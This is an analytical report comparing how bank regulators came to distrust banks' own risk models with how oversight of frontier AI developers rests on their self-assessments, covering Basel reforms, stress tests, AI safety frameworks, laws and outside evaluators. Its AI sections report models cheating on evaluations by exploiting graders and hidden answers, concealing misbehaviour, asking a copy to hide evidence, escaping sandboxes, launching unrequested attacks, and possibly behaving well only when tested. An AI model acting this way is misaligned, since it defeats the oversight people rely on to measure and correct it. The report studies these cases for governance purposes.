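The Committee kept models for trading but changed what they measure and how banks qualify to use them. Its first change, agreed in 2009, was to add stressed VaR. A bank calculates the VaR of today's positions a second time, using prices from a year of severe stress such as 2008, and adds the resulting charge to the ordinary one. This prevents a long calm period from shrinking the total charge to almost nothing. If a desk's one-day VaR averages $10 million on recent data and $25 million on stressed data, its charge rises from about $95 million to about $332 million. Banks correctly complained that this counted the same risk twice, and the Committee later replaced both figures with a single one based on stressed data.

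That change was part of a larger overhaul of the trading rules in 2016, which the Committee revised in 2019. The new measure is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Two positions with the same VaR but very different worst losses no longer get the same capital charge, provided that the model's data include the bad outcomes. The rules also assume that some positions take up to 120 days to sell or hedge, instead of ten. If too few real trades support a price, the bank must set aside separate capital for it instead of relying on a smooth series of estimates.

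Banks now need permission to use their own models for each trading desk. A desk that breaches its 99% VaR on more than 12 days in a year loses that permission and moves to the standardised charge. The desk in the earlier example, which understated its VaR by 30% and came out slightly ahead under Basel II, would probably now lose its model and face the standardised charge, which is usually higher.

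Each desk must also show that the daily profits and losses implied by its risk model match those from the models its traders use to price their positions, a test Bear Stearns would probably have failed.

All this is expensive to build and run, and some large banks have chosen the standardised method for most of their desks. Critics see this as a loss of risk management, but banks can still use models internally, and supervisors were learning little from models that can't pass these tests.

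### The ECB's review of internal models

The ECB became the direct supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and began a targeted review of internal models, covering those the banks already used, in 2016. Between 2017 and 2019, supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations of credit, market and counterparty risk models at 65 banks.

The review produced more than 5,000 findings for banks to fix. The ECB (2021) estimated that it added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, a 12% increase for the models investigated. At an 8% minimum, that requires €22 billion more capital. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reported that the banks' core capital ratios were expected to fall by 0.71 percentage points. According to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021), banks repeatedly underestimated how much they would lose when a borrower defaulted.

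Reuters said the banks had underreported their risks, which is accurate about the total but doesn't establish why. Many findings concerned documentation or governance, and only about a third were serious enough to have a material effect. The inspectors were also looking for rule breaches, so they were much more likely to correct a figure that was too low than one that was too cautious. Even so, a 12% increase would be surprisingly large if most of the errors had been random, and national supervisors had already approved these models.

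The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, sometimes with conditions. A review like this preserves the information in the models, which a flat rule discards. But the review took five years, and banks keep changing their models and their loans.

### Stress tests on the supervisor's own models

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve ran its first big one in 2009, on the 19 largest US bank holding companies, and found that ten of them needed $75 billion more capital in total. In that test it mostly adjusted the banks' own projections. It later built its own models and applied the same ones to every large bank, so a bank can't improve its result by making optimistic projections, though it still supplies the data on its loans. In Europe, supervisors' tests have mostly started from the banks' projections, which supervisors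 then challenge.

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used its stress test results to set part of each bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. If a bank's common equity ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test and its planned dividends equal another 0.5 points, its buffer is 4 points. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8.5%, before any surcharge for size.

Banks disliked not being able to see the Federal Reserve's stress test models, and their capital requirements changed from year to year for reasons they found hard to predict. Trade groups sued in December 2024. The Federal Reserve proposed in April 2025 to average two years of results, and in October to open the models and scenarios to public comment, according to its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). With the second proposal, it published the models' equations, variables and coefficients. American Banker's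 *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* noted that the Federal Reserve had previously been wary of publishing the models because doing so might make the tests a less meaningful guide to how banks would cope with an unforeseen shock.

The worry is reasonable, because a bank that knows the equations can load up on assets whose risk they underestimate, as banks once did with Basel I's weights. If several banks find the same gap, the next crisis may start there. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, raised another objection in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026). He thought that putting the models through public comment would make the tests stagnate. He said this was already happening, since the Board had just frozen banks' buffers at their existing levels until 2027 while it considered the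 comments.

The banks have a fair point too, because the buffer is a binding requirement and a firm can reasonably expect to see and challenge the calculation behind it. Outside experts may also find mistakes in it. According to National Mortgage News' *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, Barr preferred to make the tests non-binding, raise the ordinary minimums and let supervisors deal with each bank's weaknesses. That would resolve much of the conflict, since the Federal Reserve could then keep the test unpredictable without imposing unexpected capital requirements. But supervisors would have to act on what they found, which the SEC's staff did not do at Bear Stearns.

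The Board adopted the stress test changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese press report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), the Federal Reserve expects them to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level, and averaging starts in 2028. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the changes would weaken both the tests and the banks. Christopher Appel of the campaign group Better Markets wanted the Federal Reserve to use the tests to find weaknesses instead of to set capital. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit in early December.

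### Who supervises the investment banks

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley chose to come under the Federal Reserve's supervision in September 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it hard for them to leave. Firms had been free to leave the SEC's program, but under the act a large bank holding company that had taken government rescue money could not escape the Federal Reserve's supervision just by giving up its bank.

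The Act also repealed the SEC's separate legal scheme for supervising investment bank holding companies. The SEC originally created the CSE program because securities groups needed a supervisor to satisfy foreign regulators, and a group with that need can now ask the Federal Reserve to supervise it. Congress also let a council of regulators put other financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, without their consent, if their failure could threaten the financial system. The council used this power on four firms, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife won a court case against its designation in 2016, and by late 2018 the council had released the other three. The legal gap that Christopher Cox complained of has therefore closed for the old investment banks, but the power over other firms has been hard to use.

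The Collins Amendment, a section of Dodd-Frank, also stopped regulators from letting large banks' minimum capital fall below the level that applies to ordinary banks. The largest US banks therefore calculate their ratios both with their own models and under the standardised approach, and must meet the stricter result. For loans, this works like an output floor of 100%, so a bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates below the standardised figure. VaR models for trading positions still feed into both calculations. Banks objected to the cost of running two systems when the model-based one could only raise their requirement.

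### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Committee planned to start the 2017 reforms in January 2022, then delayed them by a year because of the pandemic. The main jurisdictions all missed the new date.

| | Start of the final Basel III rules | Treatment of banks' loan models | New trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed in March 2026; final vote expected in December | Ends them for capital | Part of the same proposal |
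| European Union | January 2025 | Floor of 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Postponed to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Floor of 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | January 2027, with new models a year later |

In the EU, the output floor would not affect the bank in the earlier example, whose modelled assets are 55% of the standardised total, until 2027. The EU also allows lower risk weights in the floor calculation for some unrated companies and mortgages until the end of 2032. The UK delayed its start partly to see what the US would do.

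US regulators first proposed their version in 2023. It would have raised the largest banks' requirements by as much as 20%, and it stalled after heavy lobbying. The March 2026 proposal goes further than the Basel Committee in that it would eliminate the model-based calculation for the largest banks. They would use a single set of standardised calculations instead, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports Federal Reserve staff estimates that common equity requirements would still fall by 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for smaller ones. The new Basel calculation alone would slightly raise the largest banks' requirements, but regulators would cut the surcharge for systemically important banks by more than that.

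Taking away a bank's model doesn't guarantee that the bank will hold more capital, because regulators still choose the standardised weights and surcharges, and banks lobby over those too. In December, banks were still asking for changes, including to the treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. These lines need no capital now, but the proposal would count 10% of the undrawn amount. According to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), banks say the charge could make them lend less, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the lines in a crisis. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

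## How far does oversight of AI developers rest on their own assessments?

While bank regulators were reducing their reliance on banks' own estimates, oversight of AI formed around the self-assessments of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

### How a self-assessment works

An AI developer writes a framework that sets capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each threshold is a level of ability at which the developer says it will use stronger safeguards. Before releasing a model, the developer's staff test for these abilities, judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, choose the safeguards and decide whether they are good enough. The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests, the pass mark and the consequence, whereas even under Basel II's advanced approach regulators fixed the capital formula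 and the minimum requirement.

The tests can miss a model's abilities, because the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring them out. If a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but one who takes the best of 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of seeing it succeed. In a 2024 review of its first year under its own framework, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques like this one, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

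### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

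- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built its own version with 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then set Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it started from an ordinary user's account and took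 full control.

No score on these tests settles the question by itself. The first condition refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether its benchmarks and the expert attacks were sufficient evidence. Its decision went against its immediate commercial interest, because the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development. The case is a counterexample to the idea that developers always bias their assessments in their own favor.

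OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, and outsiders have less information to check that judgement against. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers (smaller models that scan for abuse) and closer monitoring of risky accounts. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. But *Path to Astra* has no figure for how often an attack would get past all these defences together.

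### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons, and a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with the model on September 22.

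Its main reason was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for two other recent models.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a reasonable shortcut, but it carries forward any earlier mistake, and the earlier judgements were not firm. Anthropic found the CB-2 question much less clear for Mythos 5 in June than for previous models, and it reached its judgement on Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. A series of modest improvements could also take a model past CB-2 without any one release looking like a big step.

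Anthropic has a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which covers models that could greatly speed up AI development. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For Opus 5.5, it based its judgement partly on its internal measures, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

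### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't meet them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises a delay in only two situations, both involving what the company calls highly capable models. The working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has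 strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and a rival is about to release an equally capable one with weak safeguards. Anthropic's new policy doesn't require it to stop in this situation, as the old one did, although the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

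Anthropic's reason for the exception is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, since a pause by one company may do little to reduce the total risk. But every developer can make the same argument, and no developer would stop if they all did. The exception also depends on Anthropic's view of its competitors. The company acknowledged that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

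Anthropic published four more versions by July, the last being its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some changes strengthened the policy. For example, Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on May 26, reworded the CB-2 threshold. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording appears to raise the threshold, because a model could greatly help an expert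 team without being able to replace the world's best specialists.

Two weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That description seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one. Anthropic may have been right that the new wording describes the danger better, but it rewrote the threshold just before deciding whether a model had crossed it, and no outsider had to approve either decision.

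Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The same two executives make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Trust must also approve it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company can change the policy at any time and that the arrangement rests on trust. However, Anthropic must publish each new version with a record of the changes.

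### What the laws add

Public rules now cover much of this area. Under all the rules below, the developer still makes the main assessment. The rules differ in who else can examine it and what happens if it is poor.

| Regime | Who measures? | Who checks? | Who can compel? | Can the developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | The European Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators under the code | The Commission, since August 2, 2026 | Only by keeping its models off the EU market, though the code is optional |
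| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody routinely | The attorney general, in court | Not while the law covers it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general, in court | Not while the law covers it |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developer | Auditors, from 2028 | The state | Not while the law covers it |
| White House accord | Developer | An external auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Yes |

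The EU AI Act has the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following the code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter write their own framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act another way.

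Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and, if those aren't enough, to test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can ask for access to the source code, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the American regimes in the table gives officials a comparable right to test a model. How useful these powers are will depend on how often the AI Office uses them and whether it can hire people who understand the models.

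California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

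The attorney general can therefore take a developer to court for breaking its own framework, which isn't possible under a voluntary policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent it from dropping a promise. Anthropic also keeps the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

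New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar design. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a second violation can reach $3 million. Unlike California's law, it will give the state permanent staff to assess developers, in a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking by introducing audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described and kept its promises. That would catch a false report, but it would catch a weak threshold only if the auditor also judged the framework itself. Bank examiners had the same difficulty with default estimates.

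Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, as introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original form, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to check and certify developers, and withdraw that approval. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

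The federal government has relied on voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Companies can't be sued for breaking it and can leave at any time. It might still have some effect, because refusing an auditor would embarrass a company that signed in public.

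### What outside evaluators can see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside checks, under very different terms. It reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026), and tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September (METR, 2026).

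| Check | What METR could see or use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | METR published its full review, and promised an updated one if later changes materially affected its opinions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text |
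| Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, through an online connection, for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR signed off on the final text |

Access to a model's raw reasoning can show a reviewer why the model did something, and an unredacted report lets the reviewer check the argument against the evidence. A reviewer learns much less from ten days with a finished model, especially about how the company trained it. METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. In the system card, Anthropic noted that findings from external testing were consistent with its judgement on the AI research threshold. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the card might think outsiders had confirmed the judgement.

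These checks also depend on the developer's permission. METR did not take payment for the Opus 5.5 work, which removes one motive to please Anthropic, but an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to test the next model. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets these conditions. The terms of a required review are good, since reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, see almost everything, and can criticise the company in public as long as they protect confidential information. The policy also calls for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

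Government institutes are more independent of the developers but also rely on their consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but no British law requires developers to provide them.

The UK institute's test of Astra shows why assessments from outside the developer are useful. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

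OpenAI's own tests had pointed the other way. It gave models very hard tasks and set up decoy targets to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the institute counted completed attacks, which a more capable model will finish more often. But the institute published its result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI had started releasing the model, so anyone deciding in early September whether to use Astra had only OpenAI's more reassuring test to go on.

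On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI (September 2026). An embedded evaluator could in principle examine training runs, incident logs and models that only employees use, which a tester with an online connection can't do. The pledges are voluntary, so what the evaluators see will depend on the terms each company agrees to. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's commitment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as the model's outside testers, and METR tested it through the online connection.

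### Models used only inside the company

Most of these arrangements began when a model was released to the public, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cyber test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tied that work to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release.

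Anthropic's policy covers an internal model if the company decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, that includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish a discussion of the model's risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on how the company reviews a model before its staff start using it. According to one of its headings, catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. On that view, regulators who look only at released models miss the larger part of this risk. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Anthropic had warned in version 3.0 of the policy that future AI systems might do much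 of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence.

The laws cover developers' internal use of their models unevenly. California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state therefore learns about internal models from the developer's own summaries. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not count.

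The EU AI Act mainly applies once a developer puts a model on the market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and it often does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes. If the company plans to sell the model, its duty to assess the risks starts during development. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own research could therefore avoid much of the EU's oversight while still selling other models in Europe.

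METR is working on ways to examine this kind of use. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes methods for studying a developer's internal incidents and for judging whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. Outsiders would need access to the developer's logs to use these methods, and so far that access has depended on the developer's consent.

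## Which lessons from bank models carry over to AI, and which do not?

Outside evaluators depend on AI developers' consent, much as the SEC depended on the consent of the investment banks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that oversight of frontier AI, like bank regulation before 2008, doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the risks it finds, and that reviewing one model at a time misses risks that build up across the industry. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has proposed private oversight of AI developers and likens it to bank supervision.

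Mehta's two gaps match two of the five banking failures compared with AI below. The other three comparisons, and the judgements about how well all five hold, are inferences from the two records, not these writers' findings.

### The bank failures, one at a time

An AI developer, like a bank, can gain from a low estimate of danger. If a developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue expects a new model to bring in 10% more, each month of delay for extra safeguards would cost it about $167 million in revenue. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes that a developer that releases late also loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. He writes that OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting its safety testing time before release.

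The incentive takes a different form in AI, though. A bank saves some capital every time it lowers a PD, while a developer gains only when a lower estimate keeps its model under a capability threshold. Any bias should therefore show up in close calls, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Unlike a bank, a developer can also attract investors with a high estimate, as well as customers, because a model that is dangerous at hacking is usually good at programming. OpenAI may therefore have lost less by rating Astra Critical than it would seem from the delays alone.

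AI developers, like banks, have a motive to understate risk, but nobody has shown that their assessments are systematically biased. A few developers making a handful of close decisions a year produce far less evidence than the loan data Behn and colleagues used to find bias in German banks' risk estimates.

Bear Stearns met its capital requirement in the week it collapsed, because the ratio did not measure whether lenders would keep lending. AI developers can have the same problem, since their frameworks list particular dangers and they do most of their testing before a release. Testing at that point would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

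In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a paper from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, not a measure of it. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how. In banking terms, a capability score is like a probability of default without a loss given default or an exposure. The Basel formula could not produce a capital requirement from that alone.

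Mehta's point about finding a risk without acting on it describes the SEC's record at Bear Stearns well. Outside evaluators of AI are in a weaker position than the SEC was. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR could publish its views but could not make OpenAI do anything. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

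Governments can sometimes force a developer to act even without an AI law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, so developers learned little about what the government would require next time. Powers also help only if officials use them, and SEC staff made little use of theirs at Bear Stearns.

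A developer can leave the White House accord even more easily than an investment bank could leave the CSE program. A bank that left would have faced higher capital charges, while a developer that drops a voluntary promise mainly risks bad publicity. A developer can also rewrite its own voluntary framework, which no investment bank could do with the SEC's rule. Voluntary participation is therefore a bigger problem in AI than it was in the CSE program, though it doesn't arise in the same way under the EU AI Act or the state laws.

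The SEC's staff and the firms both believed that lenders would always accept good collateral. A similar belief in AI could be that a model's written reasoning shows what it is trying to do. METR was reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

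METR's inference is reasonable while models misbehave openly. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The SEC's memos on Bear Stearns contain no similar statement of what would undermine their conclusions. But if developers and outside evaluators all rely on a model's written reasoning and that reasoning is misleading, they will all be wrong at once, as IRB banks would have been if regulators had set the wrong correlation.

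### What banks have and AI developers lack

Banks can backtest their risk models by comparing forecasts with actual losses, though a bad model often passes. AI developers have no record of AI catastrophes to check their forecasts against. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, five years without one would be 99.5% likely under the developer's estimate and 95% likely under the true figure, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of which is right.

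Developers could still backtest narrower forecasts. Before a release, a developer could write down how often it expects attackers to get past its safeguards and which abilities it thinks the model lacks, then compare these forecasts with what happens. The comparison would show whether the developer tends to be too optimistic, though it would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

Banks also express their risks in money, which lets them combine losses on loans, trading and fraud in one ratio. Anthropic's CB-2 judgement is a yes or a no, Astra's refusal rate is a percentage, and METR measures ability in hours, so nobody can add them up. Touzet and colleagues want estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be, but found that published work mostly measures capabilities.

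A bank without its own risk model can use the regulators' standardised risk weights, and the output floor also depends on those weights. AI's nearest equivalent is the number of computing operations used to train a model, which the EU and California use to decide which developers to cover. As Thomas notes, this number measures the scale of training, not what the model can do.

A compute threshold also goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which get much of their ability from further training after the main run. He estimates that algorithms improve by around 400% a year. If developers needed only a quarter as many operations each year to train an equally capable model, they could match one that takes 10^26 operations today with about 6 × 10^24 two years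 later, below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who bears the loss from a bad estimate. Under the Basel use test, a false estimate could cost a bank money on its own loans. A developer that underestimates how much its model helps terrorists loses nothing in its ordinary business until there is an attack, and the victims then bear most of the harm. If a developer worth $300 billion contributed to a disaster costing $3 trillion, it could pay at most a tenth of the damage. Thomas expects developers to give less weight to lawsuits over such disasters because they could never pay in full. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, but a bank's shareholders lose their money first.

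This matters less when the danger is to the developer itself. If an AI agent sabotages its developer's code or leaks the developer's secrets, the developer suffers directly, so it has more reason to estimate that risk honestly than the risk of misuse by customers.

Unlike a loan being rated by a bank, an AI model could also change its behaviour because it is being assessed. If it recognises a safety test, it could behave well only during the test, and the developer might then report a false result in good faith. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation, but did not conclude that Sol had behaved well only for the test.

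### One test with three results

Because Sol cheated, METR's measure of its ability depended on a scoring decision. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

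METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its early submissions to learn about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

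| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest result is more than 20 times the lowest. By comparison, cutting the loss given default from 45% to 30% reduced a bank's capital requirement by a third, and estimates from the value-at-risk methods that Daníelsson and colleagues criticised differed about fivefold.

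METR has good reason to count cheating as failure, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But finding and exploiting a flaw is also an ability that matters for judging danger, and under the usual rule a model can score lower for being good at it. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable, so the confidence interval reaches 11,400 hours.

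Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. A developer allowed to choose the method after seeing the results could easily avoid the safeguards, much as banks with little equity tended to pick the less conservative options for their VaR models.

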